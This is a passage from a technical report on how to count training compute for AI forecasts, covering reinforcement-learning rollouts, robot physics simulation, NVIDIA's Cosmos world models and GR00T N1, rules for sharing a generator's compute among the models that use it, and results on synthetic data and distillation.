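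Those chip-hours include the rollouts if they ran on the same chips. A forecaster who works from parameters and tokens instead has to add them, and the size of the correction depends on how much reinforcement learning the developer does:

| Updates in reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training | Increase in total if all attempts are used | Increase if a quarter are used |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 5% |
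| 20% | 6% | 22% |
| 100% | 17% | 67% |

The corrections in the first row are smaller than most errors in compute estimates, while those in the last row could change a forecast. Epoch AI wrote in October 2025 that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. That could not continue for long, because a model family whose reasoning training took 10% of its pre-training compute would use equal amounts for both in less than half a year, and the supply of chips would limit growth from then on. But even short-lived growth at that rate means that forecasters should not apply the small corrections for early reasoning models to later ones.

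If a frozen model grades the rollouts, Erben and colleagues would count its forward passes but not its training. A forecaster can follow the same rule fairly easily, since the grader usually processes about as many tokens as the policy generates.

A FLOP of rollouts may teach a language model less than a FLOP of search taught AlphaGo Zero. An introduction to a 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast with Eric Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo with modern tools, explains why. The search suggests a better move at every turn, so the network has a target for each move. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning for language models, a transcript that may exceed 100,000 tokens gets a single grade, and training has to identify which tokens led to the right answer. Forecasters should therefore weight generation compute differently in the two cases, even though both produce data during training.

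### What physics simulators compute

Simulating the world a robot practises in takes more computation than updating a Go board. A physics simulator advances time in steps of a few milliseconds. At each step, it checks which objects touch, then calculates the friction between them and the contact forces that stop them from passing through each other. This usually takes several rounds of calculation, because each force affects the others. The simulator combines these forces with the torques from the robot's motors to work out how each joint accelerates, then updates all positions and speeds. If the policy uses a camera, graphics code also renders an image of the scene.

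A FLOP count is a poor measure of the work in physics simulation. Checking for contacts is mostly comparing numbers and looking up data in memory, which takes time but few floating-point operations. The amount of work also changes from moment to moment, since a hand holding a cube has many more contacts than an open hand. Many simulators run on CPUs, which seldom get near their peak speed on such irregular work. The FLOP/s ratings that forecasters use for graphics chips also don't include the chips' special circuits for drawing triangles and tracing rays of light.

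Learned simulators avoid most of these problems because they are neural networks, so forecasters can count their operations as they would a teacher model's. Forecasters can quantify the compute used by hand-written simulators in three ways.

The most direct method is to count floating-point operations. A developer can do this with tools that read a chip's internal counters, but an outsider could only guess. The count is nominally comparable with training compute, but it omits comparison operations, memory access and the work of special circuits.

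An outsider can more easily multiply chip-hours by peak speed, which gives an upper limit, often a very loose one. A V100 peaks at 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in the 16-bit matrix arithmetic that neural networks use, but only at about 1.6 × 10¹³ in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is closer to what a physics simulator does. Using the 16-bit peak for a simulator therefore overstates its compute about eightfold, even before accounting for utilisation.

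The third way is to report cost or energy instead of FLOP. Both work across different kinds of hardware, and both show who can afford the project. Epoch AI estimates the power draw of training hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the power per chip, by 1.82 for the rest of the server, and by a factor for cooling and other losses (1.08 in 2025). A forecaster could apply the same method to simulation machines, with a different server factor. But prices and energy efficiency change every year, so forecasters can't use either measure to extend a long trend without adjusting it.

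### A robot hand from 2019

OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand shows how much the unit of measurement matters. OpenAI trained a policy in simulation to turn the cube with a single humanoid robot hand, then ran it on a real one. According to *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), training took several months and used 64 V100 GPUs and 920 worker machines with 32 CPU cores each. The GPUs updated the policy, while the workers ran the simulator and the policy's forward passes, collecting about 13,000 years of simulated experience in total.

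The table compares the two groups of machines at any given moment. Its rough assumptions are that each CPU core peaks at 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s and costs $0.04 an hour, that each GPU costs $2.50 an hour, and that each worker machine and each GPU draws 300 watts, with Epoch AI's server factor added for the GPUs.

| Unit | 920 worker machines | 64 GPUs | Workers ÷ GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s, with 16-bit matrix arithmetic on the GPUs | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 8.0 × 10¹⁵ | 0.3 |
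| Peak FLOP/s, with 32-bit arithmetic on the GPUs | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 2.4 |
| Cost per hour | $1,180 | $160 | 7 |
| Power, before cooling | 276 kW | 35 kW | 8 |

In the first row, simulation was a minor part of the project by the usual conversion from hardware to FLOP, but it took seven or eight times as much money or power as updating the policy. The actual ratio of simulation FLOP to update FLOP might have been below 0.3 if the simulator used its processors less efficiently than the updates used the GPUs.

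If the workers ran for four months, they used about 9,800 core-years to simulate 13,000 years of experience, so the simulator ran only about 1.3 times as fast as real time on each core. This is an average over several versions, because OpenAI changed the simulation and the network along the way. The average also leaves out the images OpenAI rendered to train a separate vision model, which located the cube from camera pictures.

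A forecaster in 2019 could have used the CPU bill to judge who could afford to repeat the project, but it would have been a poor guide to how capable the hand was. A faster simulator could have produced the same 13,000 years of simulated experience on a tenth of the machines, and the policy would have learned the same things.

### Simulation on graphics processors

Simulators have since become faster, and developers now often run thousands of copies of a robot in parallel on the same GPU that trains the policy, so the data doesn't have to travel between machines. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes training a humanoid robot to walk in that time on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. The card peaks at about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, so in 15 minutes it could perform at most 7.4 × 10¹⁶ such operations for simulation and training combined.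 That is less than a millionth of the training compute of SmolLM2, the small language model used earlier as a teacher.

Simulation and training share one chip, so an outsider can't separate them from the total time, though a developer can time each phase. To illustrate the FLOP involved, suppose 4,096 simulated robots each make one decision, and the developer then trains on eight batches of 8,192 decisions drawn from recent experience. Each decision enters training 16 times on average. If the networks have a million parameters in total, the updates take 6 × 10⁶ × 16, or about 10⁸ FLOP per decision. If the physics between two decisions takes 10⁷ FLOP, simulation adds about a tenth to the compute for updates.

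The simulation could still take half of the 15 minutes or more, because its steps must run one after another and make little or no use of the chip's fast matrix circuits. A forecaster who divided the chip's peak FLOP between simulation and training according to time would then conclude that simulation took at least as much compute as training. That ratio of simulation to training compute is about ten times the one from the direct count.

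### When simulation matters

The ratio depends mainly on the size of the policy:

simulation compute ÷ update compute = S ÷ (6 × N × t × k)

S is the simulator's FLOP per decision, N is the policy's parameter count, t is the number of tokens the policy processes per decision (1 for a simple network that reads joint angles), and k is how many times the developer trains on each decision. The table uses invented but plausible values, with S set to 10⁷ FLOP for physics alone and 10⁹ for physics plus a simple camera image.

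| Policy | Simulation per decision | Updates per decision | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, 1 million parameters, trained on once | 10⁷ FLOP | 6 × 10⁶ FLOP | 1.7 |
| The same, trained on 16 times | 10⁷ FLOP | 9.6 × 10⁷ FLOP | 0.1 |
| Grasping with a camera, 50 million parameters, 256 tokens | 10⁹ FLOP | 7.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP | 0.01 |
| Following spoken instructions, 3 billion parameters, 300 tokens | 10⁹ FLOP | 5.4 × 10¹² FLOP | 0.0002 |

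For the largest policy, a forecaster can ignore the simulator's FLOP even if the estimate of S is off by a factor of 100. The policy's own forward passes during rollouts matter far more, since they add a third to the compute used for updates when the developer trains on each decision once.

Simulation can account for most of the FLOP when the policy is very small or the scene is unusually hard to simulate. Photorealistic images might take 100 times as much compute as simple ones, which would raise the ratio for the grasping policy to 1.3. Cloth, liquids and other soft materials can also take far more compute than rigid objects. Even then, a capability forecast should treat the simulator's FLOP with caution, because the policy learns only from the experience this compute produces. The number, variety and realism of the simulated hours together probably predict capability better.

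As the robot hand showed, simulation can account for most of a budget but only a modest share of the peak FLOP, so a forecast of who can afford to train a robot should include the price of the simulation machines. If an estimate lists simulated hours, core-hours, GPU-hours and the type of hardware separately, other forecasters can convert them into whichever unit they need.

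## Measuring world models and dividing their cost among users

Training a world model can take far more compute than training the policies that learn from it. For example, training the largest model in NVIDIA's Cosmos family took about 20 times as much compute as training GR00T N1, a robot policy that learned from generated video. Training the whole family may have taken almost 200 times as much. How much of this compute is attributed to the policy therefore matters more than any error in measuring the video generation.

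### How NVIDIA built Cosmos

Cosmos is a family of openly available world models that NVIDIA first released in January 2025. A Cosmos model takes a stretch of video and a description of what happens next, which can be a text prompt or a robot's action, and generates the video that follows. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes how NVIDIA built the first release.

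NVIDIA started with about 20 million hours of video. Its software cut the video into clips without scene changes and removed clips that were static, blurred, covered in text or taken from video games. A vision-language model with 13 billion parameters then wrote captions. Removing near-duplicates, about 30% of the data, left roughly 100 million clips for pre-training.

The captions are synthetic text, so some of the compute used to build Cosmos went to generating data. One H100 could caption about two clips per second, so 100 million clips took at least 14,000 H100-hours. That is less than 0.1% of the chip time NVIDIA had available for training. Decoding and re-encoding the video also took a lot of processing, but GPUs have dedicated circuits for it that a FLOP count leaves out.

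The next component is the tokenizer, a small neural network that compresses video into tokens. A clip of 121 frames at 1280 × 704 pixels contains about 109 million pixels, which the largest Cosmos model processes as 56,320 tokens.

NVIDIA trained two kinds of world model on these tokens. Its diffusion models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, generate a whole clip at once by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Its autoregressive models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, predict one video token after another, as a language model does with text. NVIDIA then trained each of these four models further to follow both a text prompt and earlier video, making eight models in total.

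Developers can adapt these general models to their own machines with a smaller dataset. NVIDIA calls this stage post-training and did it for camera movement, robot arms and self-driving cars.

*World Simulation With Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* summarises two newer models that NVIDIA announced in 2025. Cosmos Predict 2.5 replaces three separate models with one and generates clips of up to 30 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds for the first diffusion models. Cosmos Transfer 2.5 turns the output of a physics simulator into photorealistic video. It is 3.5 times smaller than its predecessor, so it should take about 3.5 times fewer FLOP per token.

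A compute estimate for a policy trained on video from Transfer 2.5 needs to include both the simulation and the video generation. If developers replace three world models with one, more policies share that model's training compute.

### Training compute

All the world models in the first release came from a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips over three months. With the hardware method, a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip and 35% utilisation, this gives

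10⁴ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × (90 × 86,400) × 0.35 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is an upper estimate for the family because it assumes that every chip was busy for the whole three months and includes any failed runs and experiments on the same cluster. It is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but that threshold applies to single models.

Forecasters can check the estimate using the largest model's parameter count, if they can find the number of training tokens. In an article announcing the release, NVIDIA (2025) equates the 20 million hours of video with 9,000 trillion tokens. Training a model with 14 billion parameters on all of them would take 6 × (1.4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹⁵), or 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is ten times what the cluster could have performed in three months at peak speed. The 9,000 trillion must therefore be the token count for the raw video, most of which NVIDIA never used for training.

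The number of clips is a better starting point. If each of the 100 million clips supplied one sample of 56,320 tokens, a single pass would cover 5.6 trillion tokens. The usual formula then gives 4.7 × 10²³ FLOP for the largest model.

That is too low, because the formula ignores most of the compute used by attention. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* warns that this makes it inaccurate for video diffusion models. In such a model, every token attends to every other token in the clip, so attention compute grows with the square of the clip's length. For a network of this design,

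attention compute ÷ other compute ≈ tokens per clip ÷ (7 × width)

where the width is the number of values that represent each token inside the network. The largest model has a width of 5,120, so the ratio is 56,320 ÷ 35,840, or about 1.6. The full compute is then 2.6 times what the formula gives, and one pass takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that training the largest Cosmos model took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would correspond to two or three passes over the clips. The comparison is rough because NVIDIA also trained on still images and began with shorter, lower-resolution samples. But the two figures are compatible, and both are far below the cluster's total.

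Even if all eight models had taken as much compute as the largest, the total would be 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The real total is probably well below that, because most of the models are smaller and four started from the weights of the other four. The rest of the 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be experiments, supporting models, idle chips or an error in the assumed utilisation. The 3 × 10²⁴ figure is the right one for estimating the compute used to build one particular video generator, while 2.7 × 10²⁵ is more suitable for estimating what a competitor would need to build the whole family.

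### The compute needed to generate video

A diffusion model processes the entire clip again at every step of removing noise:

generation compute per clip ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens per clip × passes × attention factor

The attention factor is 2.6, as calculated above. Many diffusion models make two passes per step, one with the text prompt and one without, and use the difference to follow the prompt more closely. With 35 steps, that makes 70 passes. For the largest Cosmos model, a five-second clip would then take about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

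Training on a clip once takes about as much compute as three forward passes, so generating the clip would take about 23 times as much compute as training a model of the same size on it. For text, generation takes a third as much compute as training. A small amount of generated video can therefore raise the generation ratio noticeably.

If a model processes a whole clip at once with full attention, the compute needed per second of video rises with the clip's length. A 30-second clip would take about 24 times as much compute as a 5-second clip, although it is only six times as long. Developers can avoid this by generating a long video in pieces, each continuing from the last few frames of the one before, as NVIDIA did with the first Cosmos models.

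### Four uses of a world model

Whether a world model's training compute counts depends on how the developer uses the model. The table applies two of the conventions described earlier.

| Use | Epoch AI counts | The rule of Erben and colleagues counts |
|---|---|---|
| Generating training video | Nothing | Nothing, if others could reuse the video |
| Supplying a policy's starting weights | All training of the world model | All training of the world model |
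| Serving as a practice environment | Nothing | Running the world model, but usually not training it |
| Planning a robot's actions | All training of the world model | All training of the world model |
| Testing finished policies | Nothing | Nothing |

(Practice and planning are two versions of one use, in which the world model stands in for the real environment, but they have different consequences.)

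For robots, Epoch AI counts the full training history of any model parameters that affect what the robot does. Its figure for RT-2, a Google DeepMind robot model, includes the training of PaLI-X-55B, the vision-language model RT-2 is based on, and of two earlier models that went into PaLI-X. Epoch AI leaves out data generation, as it does for other models, and for robots it explicitly leaves out simulation too.

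A world model that supplies starting weights clearly passes this test. Researchers at Meta fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Cosmos model on DROID, a collection of robot recordings, and Epoch AI lists the result at 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nearly all of that comes from NVIDIA's original training, since the most robot-specific training Epoch AI found in a sample of ten models was about 10²³ FLOP. If Cosmos had only generated video for a policy, it would have added nothing to the policy's figure.

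The Meta model is an imperfect example because it plans actions, whereas a policy would produce motor commands directly. A policy built from Cosmos weights would have the same training history and be treated the same way.

Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC shows how planning works. One network converts a camera image into an abstract description of the scene, in the form of a list of numbers. A second network predicts how that description will change after a given action. To move an object, the robot receives a picture of the goal and then repeats these steps:

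1. The program proposes many possible sequences of actions.
2. The world model predicts the outcome of each.
3. The program picks the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal.
4. The robot carries out the first action and takes a new image.

V-JEPA 2-AC has no separate policy. Its world model determines what the robot does, so Epoch AI counts all of its training compute, 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. The usual convention therefore includes world models used for planning as well as those that supply starting weights. That seems right for a capability forecast, because a planner can't choose good actions if the world model's predictions are wrong.

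The predictions are made while the robot works, so their compute counts as inference rather than training. A planner may need far more inference compute per action than a policy does. Someone who compares only their training compute could wrongly conclude that the planner needs little compute, when it has only shifted that compute from training to inference.

When a policy practises inside a world model, the generated video depends on the policy's current choices. The world model's forward passes would therefore count under the second question that Erben and colleagues propose, but its training normally would not. They make an exception when two models keep improving each other, in which case they count both training and running the helper model. This exception would apply if a developer updates a world model with the policy's latest attempts and then trains the policy in the updated version.

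Developers can also use a world model to rule out weak policies before they test the good ones on real robots. Tests in the world model don't change any weights, so their compute belongs under R&D. The classification is less clear if a program automatically tests many versions of a policy and keeps the best one, because the tests then help determine the final model, much as discarded samples help determine a dataset.

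The compute for testing depends mostly on the generator. Suppose a developer tests a policy on 1,000 attempts of 30 seconds each, a little over eight hours of robot time. The video models that NVIDIA used for GR00T N1 took two minutes on an L40 chip to generate one second of video, so they would need 1,000 L40-hours. A small, low-resolution version of Cosmos can generate video in real time on eight H100s, so it would need about 67 H100-hours. A single test takes little compute with either generator, but testing 100 versions of the policy with the slower one would take about as many chip-hours as generating all the training video for GR00T N1.

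### Generated video for GR00T N1

GR00T N1 is a 2.2-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA released in March 2025. It controls a humanoid robot's arms and hands based on camera images and a written instruction. *GR00T N1* (2025), NVIDIA's report on the model, is unusually helpful to forecasters because it gives chip-hours for both generating synthetic data and training.

NVIDIA had 88 hours of recordings in which people controlled the robot remotely. To get more, it fine-tuned existing video models on these recordings. It then gave the models the first frame of a recording and a new instruction, such as using the other hand or putting the object somewhere else. The models generated 827 hours of video. A language model that can read images proposed the instructions and rejected videos that did not follow them.

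The videos show a robot moving but contain no motor commands, so a policy can't learn from them directly. NVIDIA trained further models to infer the action that led from one frame to a later one, and used the inferred actions as labels.

The table converts the reported chip-hours into FLOP at 35% utilisation.

| | Generating video | Pre-training the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | L40 | H100 |
| Chip-hours | 105,000 | 50,000 |
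| Peak speed, 16-bit | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s |
| Total | 2.4 × 10²² FLOP | 6.2 × 10²² FLOP |

Generation took more than twice as many chip-hours as training but only 0.38 times as many FLOP, because an H100 is more than five times as fast as an L40. Using chip-hours as a substitute for FLOP, as in the earlier estimate for SYNTH, would therefore overstate the ratio of generation to training compute more than fivefold.

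Assuming the same utilisation for generation and training is more reasonable here than for text, because a diffusion model processes all the tokens of a clip at once, so the chip spends less time waiting for data from memory. But NVIDIA does not report utilisation for either task. If utilisation were 20% for generation and 50% for training, the ratio would be 0.15. With those percentages reversed, it would be 0.96.

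The reported numbers are also slightly inconsistent. Generating 827 hours of video at two chip-minutes per second of video would take 99,000 chip-hours. NVIDIA describes the run as taking 1.5 days on 3,600 chips, which would be 130,000 chip-hours. The reported total of 105,000 is between the two. If the 827 hours are what remained after the language model rejected many videos, the true total could be higher than all three figures.

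The ratio of 0.38 compares generation compute with the compute for the policy's pre-training alone. The policy is built on a pretrained vision-language model, which is based on SmolLM2 and an image encoder. Epoch AI estimates GR00T N1's training compute at 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP with these earlier models included, which lowers the ratio to 0.17.

This leaves out some smaller items. NVIDIA fine-tuned the video models with 100 passes over 3,000 recordings. If each recording was 30,000 tokens and the model had 14 billion parameters, fine-tuning took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP excluding attention, or 3% of the compute for generation. Checking the videos probably took less, because the language model processed only eight frames from each.

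The ratio also excludes simulation. NVIDIA generated 780,000 demonstrations in a physics simulator in 11 hours. They are equivalent to 6,500 hours of robot motion, about eight times as much as the video models produced. *GR00T N1* does not say what hardware the simulator ran on, so an outsider can't convert the 11 hours to FLOP.

All of these items are small compared with training the video generator. *GR00T N1* cites three families of video models, and Epoch AI names Cosmos as a source of GR00T N1's training data. The table shows the effect of adding Cosmos's training compute to the policy's.

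| What the figure includes | Total | Compared with Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Training the policy and its pretrained base | 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 1 |
| The same, plus generating the video | 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.2 |
| The same, plus training the largest Cosmos model | 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 23 |
| The same, but with the whole Cosmos family | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 190 |

NVIDIA again used generated video to train the next version, GR00T N1.5. It trained the model on about 1,000 H100s, with a data mixture that included robot videos from a pipeline called DreamGen. A company that builds a good video generator will tend to use it for many policies, and if the generator is open, other companies will too.

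### Rules for dividing the cost

The table applies four attribution rules to the 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train Cosmos, for cases where 1, 10 or 100 policies learn from its video. Each entry is the part of that compute assigned to one policy. The last column is the total assigned to all 100 policies.

| Rule | 1 policy | 10 policies | 100 policies | Sum for 100 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cost to each | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
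| Running cost only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Largest component only | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |

Anyone who prefers Epoch AI's estimate for the largest model can divide every entry by nine.

Cosmos's full training compute can be counted toward each policy that uses it, which is how forecasters treat pretrained base models. Each policy's figure then includes all the compute needed before the policy could exist, and it doesn't depend on how many other users there are. But the figures can't be added up, because the sum for 100 policies would include Cosmos's training 100 times.

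Counting Cosmos's full compute toward every policy that learned from its video also hides most of the difference in compute between those policies. A policy with one million parameters and one with three billion would both come out at about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a plot of robot performance against compute would mostly show which policies had used Cosmos.

It is also unclear where to stop counting compute. NVIDIA used a captioning model to build Cosmos. Training that model took compute too, and its developers may have used text from another model. A full count would include the training of every model in the chain.

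The **running-compute-only** rule counts the forward passes that generated a policy's video, but none of the generator's training. Erben and colleagues use this rule for frozen teachers and reward models when they count them at all. It requires no information about other users, and a developer can calculate the total as soon as generation finishes.

Totals can still include the compute used to generate videos more than once if several policies learn from the same videos. This could easily happen, because NVIDIA published training data for GR00T N1. A larger problem for forecasters is that the rule treats all generators alike. Generating an hour of video takes the same compute with a well-trained world model as with a poor one of the same size, but the well-trained model's video should be much more useful.

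**Equal shares.** This is the only one of the four rules under which the compute charged to users adds up to what NVIDIA used. But nobody knows the number of users in advance. If ten policies shared Cosmos, a policy like GR00T N1 would have a total of 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If 90 more appeared, its total would fall to 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, although the policy had not changed. Cosmos's weights are free to download, and nobody could tell from the number of downloads how many people had trained a policy on its output.

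Equal shares also charge a developer who generates one hour of video as much as one who generates a thousand. Dividing by use would be fairer:

share = generator's training compute × this user's running compute ÷ everyone's running compute

The running compute for GR00T N1 was 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. About 1,100 projects of that size would use as much compute running Cosmos as NVIDIA used to train it. A forecaster who expects that much use over the model's lifetime would assign one FLOP of training compute to each FLOP of running compute. GR00T N1's share of the training compute would then be another 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, bringing its total to 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. If Cosmos got a tenth of that use, the share would be ten times as large.

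Accountants do something similar when they spread the price of a machine over the number of parts they expect it to make. The expected use is still a guess, but it is a single number everyone can see, and a forecaster who changes it can update every policy's share at once.

Erben and colleagues propose counting only the largest component's compute, but for a different situation, in which a developer combines the weights of several trained models into one. If ten models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP to train are combined into a mixture-of-experts model, it would count as 10²⁵ FLOP rather than 10²⁶, because combining models doesn't add their abilities together. They admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, and say they would reconsider it if that became common.

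The rule works poorly for models that only supply data. Cosmos is so much larger than any policy trained on its data that the rule gives almost the same result as adding Cosmos's full training compute to the policy's, with the same double counting. If the student is larger than the generator, the rule leaves out the generator's training. With one generator and one student, the rule doesn't change the answer much, because the result is always at least half of the full sum. It matters more when a policy learns from several generators of about the same size, because the rule then counts only one of them.

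For merged models that share a base, Erben and colleagues would count the base once and then add the compute specific to each model. That idea carries over better to shared generators, at least for totals. A forecaster adding up an industry's compute can list Cosmos as its own entry, dated to when NVIDIA trained it, and assign none of its compute to the policies. This avoids double counting and guessing the number of users, and it records the compute in the year it was used. With either kind of share, part of the compute for a model trained in 2024 could appear in the figures for a policy trained in 2027.

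### The same rules for language-model teachers

Three of these rules correspond to values of b in the sum that Busbridge and colleagues use for distillation, where b is the share of the teacher's training compute counted toward a student. Counting all of the training compute sets b to 1, counting only the compute used to run the teacher sets it to 0, and dividing the training compute equally among n students sets it to 1/n.

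In the experiment with rewritten web pages, about 730 students would have to share the teacher's training compute before each one's share was as small as the compute used to train that student. The rule for dividing the teacher's compute matters little when the student is very large. If the same teacher had supplied text to K2-Horizon's largest model, which took 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train, counting all 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP of the teacher's training would have added 5%. Forecasters can therefore check whether the generator took more compute to train than the student before choosing a rule.

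Phi-4 is a harder case because OpenAI trained its teacher model, GPT-4o, mainly to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 45 times that of phi-4's pre-training. Dividing GPT-4o's compute equally among its student models would assign none of it to customers, who presumably accounted for most of the model's use.

Dividing GPT-4o's training compute by use handles this better. Only OpenAI could supply the number of tokens GPT-4o wrote over its lifetime, but if it was 100 trillion, phi-4's 580 billion synthetic tokens would be 0.58% of them. That share of GPT-4o's training compute would be 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 26% of phi-4's pre-training compute, which is similar to the estimate of the compute used to generate the text. If GPT-4o wrote ten times as many tokens, the figure would fall to under 3% of phi-4's pre-training compute.

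### A default for forecasters

For a capability forecast, the most practical choice is to include the compute used to run the generator in the model's figure and to record the generator's name and training compute in a separate field. A developer can measure this running compute, and it doesn't change when other people use the generator. The separate field helps distinguish good generators from poor ones. With enough data, a forecaster can then test whether models trained with more heavily trained generators perform better for the same running compute, which a single total would not allow.

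For GR00T N1, such a record would list 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP for direct training, 2.4 × 10²² FLOP for generation, an unknown amount for simulation, and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the largest Cosmos model.

A generator that a developer trains for one policy and never uses again should be an exception. The policy's figure should include all of the compute used to train it, because it has no other users and the developer would not have trained it otherwise. For the same reason, the figure should include the developer's own fine-tuning of a shared generator. For GR00T N1, that means adding the about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP that NVIDIA used to adapt the video models to its robot, even if the figure excludes the original training of Cosmos.

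## Checking whether generation compute predicts capability

Counting generation compute improves a capability forecast only if it explains differences in performance that direct training compute leaves unexplained. A forecaster can write the question as an equation:

score = a + b × log(D) + c × log(1 + r)

D is direct training compute, r is the generation ratio, and a, b and c are constants to fit. If c equals b, the last two terms combine into b × log(D × (1 + r)), so a FLOP of generation adds as much to predicted capability as a FLOP of training. If c is zero, knowing r doesn't help predict capability.

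The best way to find c is an experiment that keeps D fixed, varies r, and measures performance on text or tasks kept out of the training data. A developer can raise r by using more generated text, a larger teacher, more drafts per text or stricter selection, and should vary these separately because each may have its own c. The fitted constants then have to predict the scores of models that were not used in the fit.

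Fitting the equation to published models is less reliable. The models with the highest r tend to be small and recent, so c would also include the effects of every other improvement developers made in the meantime.

### Rewritten web pages

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this test for text. Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on mixtures of original and synthetic text. The original text was web pages from CommonCrawl, with no quality filter. To make the synthetic text, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrote some of these pages in clear, encyclopedic English or as questions and answers. Models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens used the same direct compute, whatever the mixture. Kang and colleagues then measured the models' loss on 15 other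 collections of English text.

The table shows the results for rewritten pages. The generation ratios are estimates for a student with 1 billion parameters. The lower figure counts only the teacher's writing, and the higher one assumes the teacher also read a page of the same length.

| Share of rewritten text | Generation ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Baseline |
| One-third | 0.8–1.6 | Same loss as the baseline with 5–10 times less training, at larger data budgets |
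| Two-thirds | 1.6–3.1 | About the same as one-third |
| All | 2.3–4.7 | No better than the baseline |

Using rewritten text for a third of the training text helps a great deal, but generating more than that doesn't. With one-third rewritten text, pipeline compute is 1.8 to 2.6 times direct compute, but the student does as well as one with 5 to 10 times the direct compute. Counting generation at full weight therefore raises the forecast, but not enough. The weight w introduced earlier would have to be between about 2.6 and 12. When all the training text is rewritten, the student uses the most generation compute and gains nothing from it, so w is about zero.

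Some of the benefit of rewriting may come from cleaning up bad pages, which a small classifier could have removed with much less compute. But cleaning is unlikely to explain all of it, because in the experiment by Niklaus and colleagues, the student trained with rewritten pages also beat one trained on filtered web text.

Kang and colleagues trained about 400 more models to find the best share of synthetic text in the training data. For text rewritten in an encyclopedic style, it was about 30% at every scale they tried. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% to 30% as models and datasets grew. Training on textbook chapters that the same Mistral model wrote from scratch was riskier. Models trained on one-third textbook text overtook those trained only on web text after about 20 billion tokens, but models trained on two-thirds textbook text did worse.

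They also tested whether a larger teacher writes better training data. Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrote the same pages for a student with 1 billion parameters, which trained on 5 billion tokens. The 8-billion model's text was consistently better than the 3-billion model's. The 70-billion model's questions and answers were about as good as the 8-billion model's, but its encyclopedic text was worse. When synthetic text makes up 20% of the training tokens, the largest share tested, switching from the 8-billion to the 70-billion teacher raises r from about 0.5 to 4.7, excluding the compute used to process prompts. This makes total pipeline compute 3.7 times as large without improving the student.

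If an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 30% share were also best for large students, generation compute would hardly matter at the frontier. Including the pages the teacher reads, r would be about 0.16 for a student with 10 billion active parameters and 0.016 for one with 100 billion. These figures are extrapolated from students with at most 3 billion parameters. The loss measurements also left out code and mathematics, and a strong teacher probably matters more for solving problems than for rewriting pages.

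*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) presents SynthLLM, a system that turns pre-training text into synthetic datasets, and provides some evidence on mathematics. The loss followed a predictable curve as the amount of synthetic text grew, but improvements levelled off near 300 billion tokens. Larger models approached their best performance with fewer tokens. A developer who then generated another 300 billion tokens with this method would double its generation compute for little benefit. The limit may differ for other subjects or for a mixture of methods.

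### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Busbridge and colleagues fitted a scaling law for distillation to students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. Their students learned only from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. In shortened form, the law is

L_S = L_T + M × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's, and N_S and D_S are the student's parameter count and number of training tokens. M depends on the teacher's loss and on the loss the same student would have reached if trained directly on text. The law predicts the measured losses to within about 1%.

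The equation doesn't include the teacher's size, so two teachers with the same loss produce equally good students, even if one has twice as many parameters and takes twice as much compute to run. A developer can often reach the same loss with a smaller teacher by training it for longer, which reduces generation compute without making the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues found that this is worthwhile when the student needs many tokens.

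Busbridge and colleagues found that student models eventually got worse as their teachers improved. This known effect, called the capacity gap, occurs because the teacher's predictions become too hard for the student to imitate.

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation does worse than ordinary training if a single student's total compute includes the teacher's training, and otherwise does better only up to a certain budget. They found that both results hold even when leaving out the compute used to run the teacher. In the equation at the start of this section, c would be positive for students trained on few tokens and would fall to zero or below as D grew.

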